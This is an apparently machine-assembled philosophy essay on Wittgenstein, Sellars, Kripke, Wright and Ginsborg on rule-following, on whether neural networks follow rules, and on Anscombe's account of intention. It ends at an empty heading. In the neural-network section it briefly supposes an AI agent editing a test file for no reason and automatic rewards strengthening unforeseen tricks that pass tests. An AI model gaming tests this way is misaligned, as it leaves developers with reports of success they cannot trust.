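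The teacher cannot settle the matter by interpreting the order either. What the pupil wrote fits the interpretation "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that", and the pupil can misunderstand any further explanation in the same way. If an order meant something only through an interpretation, every number would agree with it on some interpretation and conflict with it on another, so it would be pointless to speak of agreement or conflict (§201). Wittgenstein infers that there is a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation. We show this grasp, from case to case, in what we call following the rule and going against it.

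The question in §211 of the *Investigations* is how a pupil can know how to continue an ornamental pattern by himself, however well a teacher has taught him with examples, encouragement and correction. Wittgenstein asks in return how he himself knows. If that means "Have I reasons?", he answers, "my reasons will soon give out. And then I shall act, without reasons."

Suppose the pattern runs leaf, leaf, flower. The pupil can say that he drew a flower because there were two leaves before it. If asked why a flower should follow two leaves, he can say that the pattern repeats. If asked why a flower here counts as repeating it, he has no further answer. He had reasons for drawing the flower, but neither he nor his teacher has a reason for taking the pattern in this way rather than another.

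Wittgenstein adds in §212 that if someone he fears orders him to continue a series, he will do it quickly and with perfect assurance, and the lack of reasons will not trouble him. A frightened man does have a reason to continue the series, because he fears what will happen if he refuses. If the order is to add 2, he also has a reason to write 1002 after 1000. But he has no further reason for taking "add 2" as he does. He can therefore write 1002 on purpose and for a reason, even though his reasons come to an end.

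In §217 Wittgenstein says that someone who asks how he can follow a rule might be asking what causes him to act as he does or what justifies it. Once the rule-follower has exhausted the justifications, he has reached bedrock and his spade is turned. He is then inclined to say, "This is simply what I do." He says this when he has no justifications left, so he is not offering the fact that he acts this way as one last justification.

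In §219 Wittgenstein writes "I follow the rule blindly", meaning that he does not choose among possible continuations. Crispin Wright later built an account of rule-following on this remark. According to §213, someone could in certain circumstances have doubted how to continue a series, but it does not follow that he did doubt it, or that he must have settled on an interpretation first. Someone who follows a rule blindly still pays attention to it. The pupil looks at the leaves, and he would draw something else if the pattern were different.

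### Calling a sensation "pain"

The remark in §289 belongs to a different discussion, about whether someone could have a language for his sensations that nobody else could understand. In §258 Wittgenstein imagines a man who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation. He has given the sign its meaning only by concentrating on the sensation. When he writes "S" again a week later, nothing distinguishes using the sign correctly from merely seeming to. He could try to check it against his memory of the first occasion, but he has no way to check the memory. In §265 Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to confirm that its reports are true.

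Wittgenstein considers the claim that a person who reports a pain is at least justified before himself. He asks what that could mean, and adds, "To use a word without a justification does not mean to use it wrongfully." Anscombe's older translation has "without right" where the 2009 translation has "wrongfully". Her wording suggests that the speaker is entitled to the word, and the 2009 wording that he does nothing wrong in using it. In both translations, Wittgenstein denies only that a person who lacks a justification must be misusing the word. He does not claim that the speaker has a secret justification that he cannot put into words.

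A woman who tells her dentist that a tooth hurts has not compared the sensation with a remembered sample of pain, because people do not identify their sensations by criteria (§290). If she said that she knew what "pain" means but wasn't sure whether this was pain, the dentist would not understand her (§288). She uses the word correctly because she has learned a language they share. If people never groaned or grimaced, as an objector suggests in §257, nobody could have taught her the word.

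What is true of the word "pain" is not necessarily true of actions. The woman may act for a reason when she goes to the dentist and when she tells him about the tooth. But she does not decide to count the sensation as a pain the way someone may decide to turn left.

### Justification without articulation

Philosophers sometimes say that an act can be justified even if the person cannot put a reason for it into words. This could mean that she has a reason but does not state it, or that she has no reason to give but acts correctly by the standards of a practice. Or she may merely have reacted, as people do when a door slams, in which case it is hard to see what "justified" could mean.

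The Blue Book supports the idea that a reason can be unspoken. The painter who copied his sample without a word had a reason for choosing that colour, and he could give it just by pointing. Queloz adds that pointing to a colour gives a reason only where people have the concept of colour.

Wittgenstein does not think, however, that an unspoken reason lies at the end of the chain. In §210 an objector suggests that the teacher understands more than he can explain, so the pupil has to guess the essential thing. Wittgenstein answers that he gives the pupil every explanation he can give himself. So if the teacher had a further reason for going on as he does, he could tell the pupil. A psychologist might still discover a mechanism in the pupil that neither pupil nor teacher can describe, but by the Blue Book's standard a claim about that mechanism would be a hypothesis about causes.

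§211, §219 and §289 support the idea that an act can be correct even when nobody can give a reason for it. In §211 the teacher has no more reasons than the pupil, yet he can teach and correct him. In §219 a person who follows a rule blindly is still following it, and could fail to. In §289 Wittgenstein says outright that someone can use a word rightly without a justification.

Taken alone, §212 and §217 show only that a person may act without hesitation when he has no more reasons. A frightened man can still write the wrong number with perfect assurance, and the pupil who wrote 1004 could also say "This is simply what I do". To conclude that a person acts correctly, we also have to know that he is taking part in a practice and doing what it requires.

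Wittgenstein thinks we need bare reactions in order to learn, but he does not treat them as justified in any of these remarks. A teacher who encourages a pupil or points at something relies on the pupil to respond in the usual way. But in §206 Wittgenstein asks what happens if two people react differently to the same training, and then asks which of them is right, a question we cannot settle by their reactions.

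### Customs and mistakes

For Wittgenstein, what the pupil does with the flower is more than a causal response like a knee jerk, even after reasons have run out. In §198 he connects a signpost with what a traveller does by saying that the traveller has been trained to react to it in a particular way. An objector complains that this is only a causal connection. Wittgenstein replies that he has said something more, because a person can go by a signpost only where there is a settled custom of using them.

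In Browne's example, a friend comes to a crossroads and follows a sign to the left without thinking. A stranger who knows nothing of signposts sees a plank with a tapered end, and it makes him decide to turn left. The sight of the wood prompts both of them, but only the friend follows the sign. If she had turned right, she would have misread it, whereas the stranger could not have misread it whichever way he turned. The friend can also give a reason for turning left, which is that the sign pointed that way, but she has no further reason for taking the tapered end rather than the blunt one to show the way.

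The same holds for the driver at the red light. She can be guided by the light as a signal without recalling a rule, because she has learned a practice in which red means stop. Outwardly matching the rules of a practice would not be enough. In §200 Wittgenstein imagines two people yelling and stamping their feet in a way that we could, with suitable rules, translate into a game of chess. He asks what right we would have to say they were playing a game.

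A custom does not settle why someone acted on a particular occasion, though. A hiker who understands signposts may notice that the sign points left but turn left only because that path is shadier. Davidson argued in 1963 that the reason she acted for is the one that caused her to act.

Even if nobody can give a final reason for taking a pattern in one way, some ways of taking it are wrong. The pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 thinks he is right, but he isn't. Wittgenstein writes in §202 that thinking one is following a rule is not the same as following it. In §258 he says of the diary that if whatever seems correct to the man is correct, we can't talk about "correct" there at all. The teacher can point out that 1002 follows 1000 as 102 follows 100, and the pupil is still wrong if this doesn't convince him.

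This leaves open whether the majority decides what is right. Wittgenstein imagines two people who react differently to the same order, but does not propose a vote to settle who is right. He describes an explorer in an unknown country, who can tell that its people give and obey orders only because they behave in ways that human beings share. On this view, there could be no orders to obey or disobey without a good deal of agreement in behaviour. Readers still dispute whether that agreement also determines what is correct in a particular case.

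Even the word "pain" can be used incorrectly, although nobody can correct the woman's sincere statement that her tooth hurts. A child who says "pain" whenever she is bored has not learned the word, and adults will correct her. In §271 Wittgenstein imagines someone who constantly forgets what "pain" means and applies it to different things, but always in the usual circumstances and with the usual signs of pain. His supposed mistakes would make no difference to anything, like a wheel that turns without moving anything else.

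## Following a rule without reasons: from Sellars in 1954 to neural networks

The pupil who writes 1002 after 1000 has no final reason for understanding "add 2" as he does, yet Wittgenstein counts him as following the rule. A calculator or a neural network trained on sums will also produce 1002. If the pupil has no final reason, something else must distinguish following a rule from merely behaving in a way that fits it. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars looked for the difference in how the behaviour came about.

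### Sellars's regress

Sellars began "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954) by arguing that a seemingly obvious thesis, that learning to use a language is learning to obey the rules for its expressions, leads to an infinite regress. Suppose one rule of English is that you may call a thing "red" only if it is red. To obey this rule, and not just happen to do what it requires, a child has to understand it and act on it. But the rule is a sentence about the word "red", so she needs a language for talking about English words. If the thesis is true, she must have learned that language by obeying rules stated in yet another language, and so on without end, so she could never start.

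Sellars rejected the solution that the child only has to conform to the rules, coming to say "red" when there are red things about without understanding any rule. He thought this required too little, because behaviour can conform to a rule by accident. A toddler who bangs on a piano may hit the first four notes of a scale, but the scale does not explain why she hit them. Speakers conform to the rules of their language far too regularly for it to be an accident.

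His third option starts from the example of bees. A bee that has found clover returns to the hive and performs a dance whose turns and wiggles guide other bees to the clover. Bees dance like this because such dances helped earlier bees to survive, not because each bee has the whole dance in mind and then carries out its steps. A step can therefore occur because of the pattern it belongs to, even though nobody intends the pattern.

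Sellars called this pattern-governed behaviour. In *Meaning as Functional Classification*, Sellars (1974) explains it by selective reinforcement, which builds up the tendency to produce the pattern and extinguishes the tendency to depart from it. An intention to produce the pattern plays no part in causing the behaviour.

### The trainer's rule and the pupil's

Natural selection reinforces behaviour in bees, while parents reinforce it in children and know what behaviour they want. Sellars describes parents as reasoning that children ought to show a certain pattern of behaviour, and that parents therefore ought to do what is likely to produce it.

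This reasoning contains two kinds of "ought". An ought-to-do is a rule about what someone should do, and she has to understand it to obey it. An ought-to-be is a standard for how things should be, which a person can meet without understanding it. For example, people ought to feel sorrow for the bereaved, although feeling sorrow is not an action. When a child sees a tomato and says "This is red", her response meets an ought-to-be that she may know nothing about. It does so because her parents obeyed an ought-to-do when they taught her.

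At first, the child's responses have the pattern they do because the trainer grasps the rule. This stops the regress, since the child needs no earlier language to be trained. At this stage, Sellars says, her noises are words only "by courtesy and anticipation". Later she learns to talk about what people say, to criticise it, and finally to train herself.

Even adults do not usually act on the rules they have learned to state. In Sellars's example, Jones thinks that all men are mortal, so no non-mortals are men. Smith thinks that he is entitled to say that all men are mortal, and that this entitles him to say that no non-mortals are men, so he says it. Only Jones infers one statement from the other, while Smith reasons about what he may say. Inferring, perceiving and willing stay pattern-governed throughout life. Sellars does not count them as actions, but he thinks they make actions possible.

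A dog that sits on command reaches only the child's first stage. Its owner has a rule in mind and rewards the dog for conforming to it, but the dog will never criticise itself or another dog for sitting at the wrong word. The account is less clear about where rules first came from. Each trainer learned from an earlier one, and natural selection can explain how the earliest patterns of behaviour arose but not how anyone came to grasp a rule.

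### Plus and quus

A trainer can reinforce only a finite number of responses, and these will fit many different patterns. Saul Kripke turned this into a famous problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers below 57. A friend asks her for 68 plus 57, and she says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus, which gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 in every other case.

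She cannot refute the sceptic with her past answers, because plus and quus give the same results for those sums. For example, 2 plus 3 and 2 quus 3 are both 5. But 68 quus 57 is 5, so he says that she should answer 5 to "68 plus 57" if she wants to use "plus" as she did before. He accepts that 68 + 57 is 125, but he asks what fact about her made her word "plus" stand for addition, and he concludes that there is none.

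One candidate is her disposition last year to answer 125 if asked for 68 plus 57. Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, distinguishes three objections that Kripke raises to this answer. One is that human dispositions seem to be finite, because some numbers are too long for anyone to take in, whereas addition covers all numbers. Another is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Suppose the woman tends to forget to carry and says 115. If her dispositions fix what she means, then she means a function that gives 115 for these numbers, so 115 is the right answer for her.

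Defenders of dispositions reply to both objections by appealing to ideal conditions. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water even though it does not dissolve in a saturated solution. Similarly, the woman may be disposed to give the sum even though carelessness sometimes prevents her.

Kripke's remaining objection is harder to answer. If she means addition, she *should* say 125, but a disposition determines only what she *will* say. As Ginsborg points out, nobody thinks that salt has made a mistake when it fails to dissolve. Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas, makes a similar complaint. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) quotes him as saying that accounts based on regularities may leave no room for the difference between what people do and what they ought to do.

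Sellars can appeal to the trainer's "ought", but the sceptic can then ask what makes it true that the trainer meant plus and not quus. According to Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Kripke's own answer is that 125 is correct because it survives a community's practice of correction, not because of any inner fact.

### Castling and calling something red

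Crispin Wright thinks the trouble with explaining rule-following starts with the assumption that someone who follows a rule must be keeping track of facts about what it requires. *Rule-Following without Reasons* (Wright, 2007) begins with a case that fits this assumption. In chess, a player may castle if neither her king nor the rook has moved, the squares between them are empty, and no enemy piece attacks the king or those squares. She knows this rule, sees that the position meets its conditions, and concludes that she may castle. If she is mistaken, she may have misunderstood the rule or misread the board.

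Describing the use of "red" in the same way would require a rule that if a thing is such-and-such, it is correct to call it "red", and a premise that this tomato is such-and-such. The speaker would have to be able to recognise this condition without using the concept of red. But the only condition that will do is that the tomato is red, and recognising that requires the concept.

So on this model, a child learning the word can already pick out red things in thought and lacks only the English for it. Wittgenstein criticised Augustine for describing children this way, as if they arrived in a foreign country already speaking another language. Wright takes from Wittgenstein the view that having the concept of red consists in being able to use a word for it. If that is right, the child has no earlier thought to use as a premise.

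Wright concludes that all rule-following rests on basic cases in which people follow rules blindly. He means that no prior judgement about what the rule requires informs their response, not that they respond quickly or automatically. The response is still rational, because the speaker intends something by it and is willing to accept correction, and it can be a reason for other things she thinks and does. But her knowledge of the rule for "red" is the same thing as her competence with the word, and does not guide that competence the way the castling rule guides a chess player.

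The driver who brakes at a red light combines the two cases. Her braking fits the castling model, since the rule is to stop at a red light and the premise is that this light is red. So she can have a reason for braking even though, in Wright's sense, she has no reason for judging that the light is red.

Wright replies to the natural objection that the way the light looks is her reason for that judgement. He says the look can support the judgement in only two ways. She may be relying on a further rule, that things which look like this are red, which brings back the model. Or her experience may already present the light as red before she judges anything, as the philosopher John McDowell holds. Critics complain that McDowell's view leaves out the experience of infants and animals.

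Many philosophers of mind would also deny that the concept of red depends on language, as Wright acknowledges. Even if they are right, people do not have a reason for every application of a concept. Someone who applies a wordless concept of red must do so either on the basis of another concept or blindly, and she cannot always have another concept to use.

### The child and the parrot

Ginsborg agrees that a child need not grasp a rule before she can go on correctly, but thinks that "blindly" leaves something out. She describes a child who has learned to count by twos from hearing other people recite 2, 4, 6, 8. When the child says 42 after 40, someone asks whether she should have said 43. She may not know what 40 plus 2 is, or what saying 42 after 40 has in common with saying 40 after 38, but she is puzzled by the question and insists that 42 comes next. Her sense that 42 is appropriate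 to what came before does not depend on thinking that it accords with a rule. Ginsborg calls this primitive normativity.

Ginsborg compares the child with a parrot trained to say "green" at green things. Even if the training objects were all inedible, the parrot will say "green" when it sees a green apple. Ginsborg explains both the parrot's behaviour and the child's by their training and an inborn tendency to go on from such training in one way rather than another. But only the child takes her response to fit. Taking her response to fit helps explain how sorting green things can teach a child the concept of green, because she comes to see them as belonging together. It does not explain why she says 42, which her training and nature already explain.

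This gives Ginsborg a reply to Kripke. Someone means addition by "plus" if she is disposed to give the sum and, in giving it, to regard each answer as appropriate to her earlier ones. Suppose the woman forgets to carry and says 115. Her answer is a mistake because it is not the one she was disposed to regard as appropriate. Salt cannot make a mistake, because it does not regard anything as appropriate.

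The reply has to deal with a child who is just as sure that 43 comes next. Ginsborg offers no neutral principle to decide between the two children. She relies on our intuition that 42 is appropriate and 43 is not, and denies that it needs further support. This will not satisfy a sceptic who asks what entitles us to that intuition.

*Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* raises a different objection, that Ginsborg's theory turns into one of the two views it was supposed to avoid. If the child's sense that 42 fits is only a feeling, then she just has one more disposition, to have that feeling, and Kripke's complaint about dispositions applies again. If it is a judgement that 42 fits, then it already has a content, and Ginsborg has used a meaningful state to explain meaning. In that case one might as well say, with McDowell and Barry Stroud, that meaning cannot be reduced to anything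 simpler. Ginsborg needs an attitude that is more than a feeling and less than an ordinary judgement, and it is hard to say what that would be.

### The argument that people do it too

These accounts suggest a defence of trained networks. A critic says that a network cannot follow rules because it has no reasons for what it produces and merely responds as its training has made probable. The defender answers that people have no reasons in the end either and also respond as training and nature dispose them to, so the network is no worse off than they are in this respect.

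This answers the critic's objection as it stands, because if lacking a final reason disqualified a network from following a rule, it would also disqualify the pupil who writes 1002. But the argument does not show that the network follows rules, since a knee jerk also occurs without reasons. Sellars's mature speaker can criticise and train herself, Wright's is willing to accept correction, and Ginsborg's child takes her answer to fit. To show that a network is like them, we would need evidence that it has at least one feature of this kind.

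The argument also covers fewer acts than it may seem to. People have no further reason for calling a tomato red, but they normally do have reasons for castling or opening a window. Editing a test file is more like castling, because an agent could have based the edit on a consideration such as a mistake in the test. If no such consideration played a part, the agent had no reason for the edit where a programmer would ordinarily have one. This difference matters even though the programmer, if asked "why?" a few more times, would also have no further reason to give.

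### Correction among people and among machines

The behaviour of a network trained by reinforcement fits Sellars's definition of pattern-governed behaviour quite well, because its pattern exists as a result of training that strengthened earlier instances. However, the trainer's understanding of the rule shapes the result less than a parent's does. A parent can notice when a child says the right thing for the wrong reason, whereas an automatic reward strengthens whatever passes the tests, including a trick that the developers did not foresee. The trick would also be pattern-governed, although it would violate the ought-to-be that the developers had in mind.

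Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, denies that language models take part in rule-governed practices. When a person and a model exchange messages, only the person enforces standards of correctness, only people answer for the result, and the model's output has standing only if people take it up. To take part, a model would have to be in a position where others could challenge and sanction it, and where it bore the consequences. Fenoglio concludes that no test of a model's abilities can show that it is in this position, but leaves open whether future institutions could put it there.

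*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in reply to Gubelmann, who claims that models join norm-governed practices. He thinks they do so partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns people's judgements of a model's answers into rewards. The paper objects that taking part in norms requires experience, intentionality and accountability, and that models do not become participants just because people use them within their own practices.

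Both denials have trouble accounting for small children. A two-year-old is accountable for very little, yet adults correct her and treat her as a speaker. Fenoglio could reply that the child is growing into accountability, but this concerns her future and how adults treat her, and it explains little about what she is doing now when she calls a tomato red. Fenoglio also relies on the claim that no fact about an isolated system can determine whether norms apply to it. Ginsborg tries to show that facts about an individual can determine this.

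Correction does not have to come from people, either. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained pairs of agents that started without any language. Each agent saw only its own state but needed to know its partner's, and the two could exchange messages from a vocabulary of seven tokens. When the environment echoed an agent's messages back to it, the agents learned to detect mismatches between what they had sent and what came back. Wu and Xiao argue that the resulting code meets the criteria for a language game in Wittgenstein's sense. They leave readers to decide, according to their own philosophical views, whether the agents follow the code's rules or merely accord with them. Detecting a mismatch cannot settle this, because a thermostat also responds to the difference between its setting and the room's temperature.

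### Tacit knowledge and longer sums

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, looks for the difference inside the network. She argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, in a sense Martin Davies defined in 1990. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it contains a structure that the rule describes and that causes the behaviour, but no explicit statement of the rule.

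Her example of mere conformity is a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It may conform both to the rule that pointed ears mean a cat and to the rule that slitted pupils mean a cat. Testing the network on a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would show which rule its behaviour fits better, but not what inside the network produces that behaviour.

Budding cites an experiment by Meng and colleagues as evidence of such a structure. The researchers altered a model's internal association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris so that it located the tower in Berlin. Its answers then also put the Brandenburg Gate on the walk to the tower. A single change affected several related answers, which suggests that they had a common cause. Davies denied that neural networks could meet his conditions, and Budding says the evidence that some language models do is preliminary.

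Tacitly knowing a rule is more than conforming to it, but it does not supply an "ought". Ginsborg makes this point about the child who counts by twos. A mechanism in her brain might represent the rule and help explain why she says 42, but she has no access to it, so she cannot be relying on it when she insists that 42 is right.

Kripke's problem also affects how researchers should interpret test results. Barman and colleagues report that models trained on sums up to a certain length were almost perfect within that length, but their accuracy dropped sharply on longer sums. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range, but none removed the sudden drop. The researchers think that a model that had learned the rule for addition would get worse gradually, if at all. They add that success on longer sums would not prove that a model had learned the rule, because those sums would also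 be a finite set of cases.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models can apply the rules of invented languages, and argues from several checks on their likely training data that direct memorisation cannot explain this. That rules out a stored list of answers, but not a quus-like rule that matches the intended rule in every case so far. Addition may also be a poor guide to language. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues that researchers wrongly assume rules when they test what models know of a language, and should instead study how models generalise across its network of constructions.

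Suppose a network trained to add numbers of up to ten digits gives a wrong answer when the numbers have twelve. It may have attempted addition and slipped, or it may have learned something like quus and applied it correctly. Its dispositions fit both descriptions. The developers call the answer a mistake because they meant to train the network to add. A person who gets the sum wrong can call it a mistake herself, and if she finds the digit she forgot to carry, she will change her answer. An AI agent that checks the sum with a calculator may change its answer too, but this could be because it accepts a correction or because the calculator's result makes it likely to output a different number.

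## Anscombe's question "Why?", 1957, and its critics

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, namely the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. For example, if someone asks a woman why she changed her answer to a sum, she will probably say that she had forgotten to carry a digit.

"Why?" has other senses too, as Speaks (2004) illustrates in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*. If you say that the cafeteria is serving french fries and someone asks why, you may offer evidence, such as a sign you saw. If you say the lights went out, you may name a cause, such as a blown fuse. If you say a man suddenly left a lecture, you may give his reason, such as needing coffee. The same sentence can invite different kinds of answer. A student who says "I am going to fail this exam" may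 be making a prediction, which she supports with her earlier marks, or expressing an intention, which she explains by saying that she wants to annoy her parents.

### Why the definition looks circular

The definition is uninformative until we know which sense of "Why?" Anscombe means. If she means the sense that asks for a reason for acting, we need to know what a reason for acting is, and she admits that this is the same question.

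Anscombe uses an example to show how hard it is to distinguish reasons from causes. Someone asks why you knocked a cup off the table, and you say, "I thought I saw a face at the window and it made me jump." This answers the question "Why?", but it is not evidence that you were going to knock the cup off. It mentions something that happened beforehand, but that alone does not make it a cause rather than a reason. A man who is asked why he killed someone may say "He killed my father", which also mentions something earlier and is surely a reason.

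Anscombe therefore starts with the answers that show the question "Why?" does *not* apply, and tries to describe them without using any idea that already involves intention.

### Answers that refuse the question

One such answer is "I was not aware I was doing that." A man may know that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank is oak or that it belongs to Smith. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action under two descriptions, and the question "Why?" applies to it only under the first.

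Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, adds that reasons attach to descriptions in the same way. Suppose he sprays his lawn with grass killer, mistaking it for weed killer. He sprays the lawn because this will kill the weeds. It would be odd to say that he sprays *grass killer* on it for that reason, since that makes him sound foolish when he is only misinformed.

A person can also refuse the question by answering "It was involuntary", but Anscombe can't rely on the word "involuntary", because it is too close to "not intentional". She instead picks out some involuntary movements using the idea of knowledge without observation. You usually know whether your knee is bent without looking at it or relying on a tingle to work out that it is bent. You know in the same way that your whole body has just jerked as you were falling asleep. But you don't know the cause of the jerk in this way,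 and would have to learn it from a physiologist. Anscombe thus identifies a class of involuntary movements that a person knows of without observation but whose causes can be known only through observation.

Holton, in *Anscombe II*, doubts that the idea of knowledge without observation is clear enough for this purpose. Many people regard awareness of one's limbs as a further sense, and if it is, it may be a form of observation. Observation also doesn't always involve a sensation that one could describe separately. People with blindsight, for example, respond correctly to things they say they cannot see.

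### Mental causes

You know without observation that the face at the window made you jump. Anscombe calls the face a mental cause, meaning whatever people would mention if asked what they saw, heard, felt or thought that led up to what they did. The bottle of chartreuse that came to mind in Browne's example is a mental cause too.

A mental cause of an action need not be a reason for it. In an example from Speaks, a mental picture of a book reminds someone that she has left it at home and so makes her turn round, but the picture is not her reason for going back. Someone may also act for a reason without a mental cause, as when she goes to fetch an apple because she wants one, although no pang or image came before she got up.

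"He killed my father" is a reason because it involves ideas of good and harm. The avenger sees the killing as a wrong and his own act as harming the killer. The face can make you jump even if you don't think that it was bad or that knocking over the cup did anyone any good.

Anscombe found a case that this does not settle, "I put it down because he told me to" (§15). She compares a guest who hangs up his hat because his host tells him to with someone who turns round because a person behind him shouts "Boo!" She denies that understanding words is what gives the guest a reason, since people also copy a gesture "because he was doing it", with no words to understand. Her criterion is a matter of degree. The more we describe an act as a mere response, the more inclined we are to speak of a cause. We are more inclined to speak of a reason if the agent, in explaining himself, dwells on the significance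 of what he responded to, or if thoughts and questions surround his response. She thinks the distinction has no point in many cases.

A guest who puts a vase down the moment his host shouts is near the "Boo!" end. If he thinks the host knows how fragile the vase is, and he would have kept holding it if a child had given the order, he is near the other end. The dog that sits on command is hard to place because we can't tell how much the command means to it beyond a signal to sit.

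Readers disagree about how sharply Anscombe separated reasons from causes. She writes that a motive is not a cause at all, and Singh takes her to hold that a reason makes sense of an action from the agent's point of view without causing it. Speaks finds only the weaker claim that some reasons are not *mental* causes. In §15 she allows that one thing may be both a reason and a cause, which favours some caution about attributing a sharp separation to her.

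### "For no particular reason"

People often answer "Why?" with "I just thought I would" or "For no particular reason." In §17 Anscombe says that they have not refused the question, just as the question of how much money you have in your pocket still applies when your answer is "None". She treats "I don't know why I did it" similarly. Singh points out that people can therefore act intentionally without acting for a reason. A man who turns on a radio but sees nothing good about doing so may still be acting intentionally.

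O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, thinks the comparison with money fails. "None" answers "How much money do you have?" by giving an amount, zero, and the question doesn't presuppose that you have any. But someone who asks "Why are you raising your hand?" presupposes that you have a reason. "No reason" corrects him, just as "I didn't steal them" corrects someone who asks why you stole the tarts. If a question applies only when it has a true answer of the kind it seeks, then intentional actions done for no reason fail Anscombe's test. If "No reason" counts as an answer anyway, it is hard to see what the test requires.

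One reply is that the two answers correct the questioner in different ways. A woman who says that she didn't know her hand was up denies that raising it was something she was doing. If she says "No reason", she knows that she is raising it and that she isn't doing so in order to vote, stretch or greet a friend. O'Brien objects that the woman's knowledge would then mark the action as intentional, making the question superfluous. She also rejects the weaker claim that "Why?" applies to all *typical* intentional actions. In her view, adults usually have reasons because they are sophisticated creatures, and an idle act can be just as knowing, skilled and controlled as any other.

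O'Brien's objection succeeds against any attempt to define intentional action solely by the practice of asking for reasons. It does not show that the test is empty, because Anscombe limits how often "No reason" makes sense. If a man carefully spread all his green books over the roof and said he had no particular reason, we would not understand him (§18). She also argues that if people only ever answered "For no particular reason", there would be no such question and no intentional action (§20). Speaks replies that people in such a world might lack the *concept* of intentional action and still drum their fingers intentionally. He may be right about that world, but in ours the question gets its sense from the many times people do give reasons.

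### The man at the pump

Anscombe's best-known example shows how the answers fit together. A man is pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house where party leaders live who are exterminating the Jews. Someone has poisoned the source and told the man so, explaining that if the leaders die, good men will come to power.

Suppose we ask the man why he is moving his arm up and down, and he says he is working the pump. We ask why he is doing that, and he says he is filling the cistern. We ask why again, and he says he is poisoning the people in the house. Each answer gives a broader description of what he is doing and states his intention in doing it under the previous description. All four descriptions are of one action, because once he is pumping he doesn't have to do anything else to poison them.

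Thompson (1998), in an encyclopedia entry on *Intention*, notes that the agent's reasoning goes in the opposite order. The agent starts from the end, poisoning the leaders, and works back to a means he can use now, moving his arm. Aristotle had described this order in his account of practical reasoning. According to a passage McGinn quotes, Anscombe realised only after reaching her own results that her order was the same as Aristotle's.

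Many true descriptions of the man fall outside this order. He is contracting certain muscles and making the pump click in a rhythm, and his arm is casting a shadow that looks like a face among the rocks. He may have noticed none of this. *The Intention of Intention* (Millgram, 2026) ends the order at the change of government. It does not count the good society that the man hopes will follow as part of the action, because he has no idea how that would come about.

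The wider descriptions need not concern later effects. In another of Anscombe's examples, a person who puts ink on paper is signing her name, and by signing she is joining a petition and keeping a promise.

Suppose the man knows about the poison but says, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job of pumping." If this is true, by Anscombe's criteria he poisoned the household knowingly but not intentionally. But he can't make it true just by saying it to himself, or anyone accused of murder could choose a more convenient intention. What he does and believes limits the intentions we can attribute to him. For example, a woman who says she is going upstairs to get her camera can't also accept that the camera is in the basement and that going upstairs won't get it (§22).

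Anscombe concluded that an intention is not something extra that accompanies a movement and makes it an intentional action. If it were, she thought, one could attach any intention to any movement. Millgram finds this argument weak because an opponent can reply that an intention is a mental state that directs what a person does, and so would have to fit that person's movements and circumstances. After Anscombe, Davidson defended a causal account of this general kind.

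### Knowing what one is doing

The man can tell us that he is pumping without first watching his arm. Anscombe thinks he knows in this way what he is actually doing, and not only what he intends. She explains why by describing a shopper with a list and a detective who follows him, writing down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. Suppose both say "butter" but the basket contains margarine. The detective's mistake is in his list, which he should correct. The shopper's mistake is in what he bought, so he should change what is in the basket.

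Anscombe calls a person's knowledge of her own intentional action practical knowledge. It resembles the shopper's list, and Anscombe also compares it to the knowledge of someone who directs a building project without seeing it (§45). He knows what is going up because he is giving the orders. The difficulty for Anscombe is what to say when nobody carries out his orders. He is then wrong about what is going up, but the mistake is in the work, since he made no observations that could be mistaken.

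In a famous objection, Davidson describes a man who presses hard as he writes because he wants to make ten carbon copies at once. The man doesn't know whether the pressure is reaching the last sheet. Davidson thinks that if it is, the man is making ten copies intentionally without knowing it.

Clark, in *Essays on Anscombe's Intention*, reports Thompson's reply that a person in this situation would normally look through the sheets and redo any that had not come out. All along, he is therefore making ten copies and knows it, even if the first attempt fails. A man who has only one chance and can't check is more like someone who buys a lottery ticket in order to win.

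Clark objects that in some ordinary cases nobody checks. A form says, "Press hard, you are making ten copies." You press hard and never look at the other sheets. You could look, and you are likely to succeed, so the case is unlike a lottery. If someone asked whether you were making ten copies, you might have to say that you didn't know. Yet you do know that you are pressing hard in order to make ten copies.

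A weaker principle from the philosopher Kieran Setiya allows for this case. It requires only that whoever acts intentionally is doing *something* she believes she is doing, which here is pressing hard. Speaks accepts the principle but says that it can't tell us which actions are intentional, because a woman who knows that she is flipping a switch may be alerting a burglar without intending to. Anscombe's order of means to ends can distinguish the two cases, since the man presses hard in order to make ten copies, but the woman does not flip the switch in order to alert the burglar. The carbon-copy case therefore refutes the claim that people always know what they are intentionally doing, but it is not a strong objection to the "Why?" test. If asked why he is making ten copies, the man would not say that he was unaware of it, but might answer that ten offices need one.

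Speaks also describes a dizzy man who knows without observation that he is falling and that dizziness is the cause, though he isn't falling intentionally. This refutes a definition of intentional action as knowing what one is doing and what is causing it. But Anscombe's summary in §16, which Holton quotes, already allows for involuntary acts with mental causes, and it requires an answer to "Why?" that gives a reason, which "I'm dizzy" does not.

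Self-deception is harder for her to deal with. A man may give money to a hospital to impress his neighbours but sincerely believe that he does it out of kindness. The question "Why?" applies, so his gift counts as intentional under her test, but his answer gives the wrong reason. We therefore can't use the test alone to determine which consideration moved him. Psychologists have since tested whether people's answers are true.

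### Creatures that cannot answer

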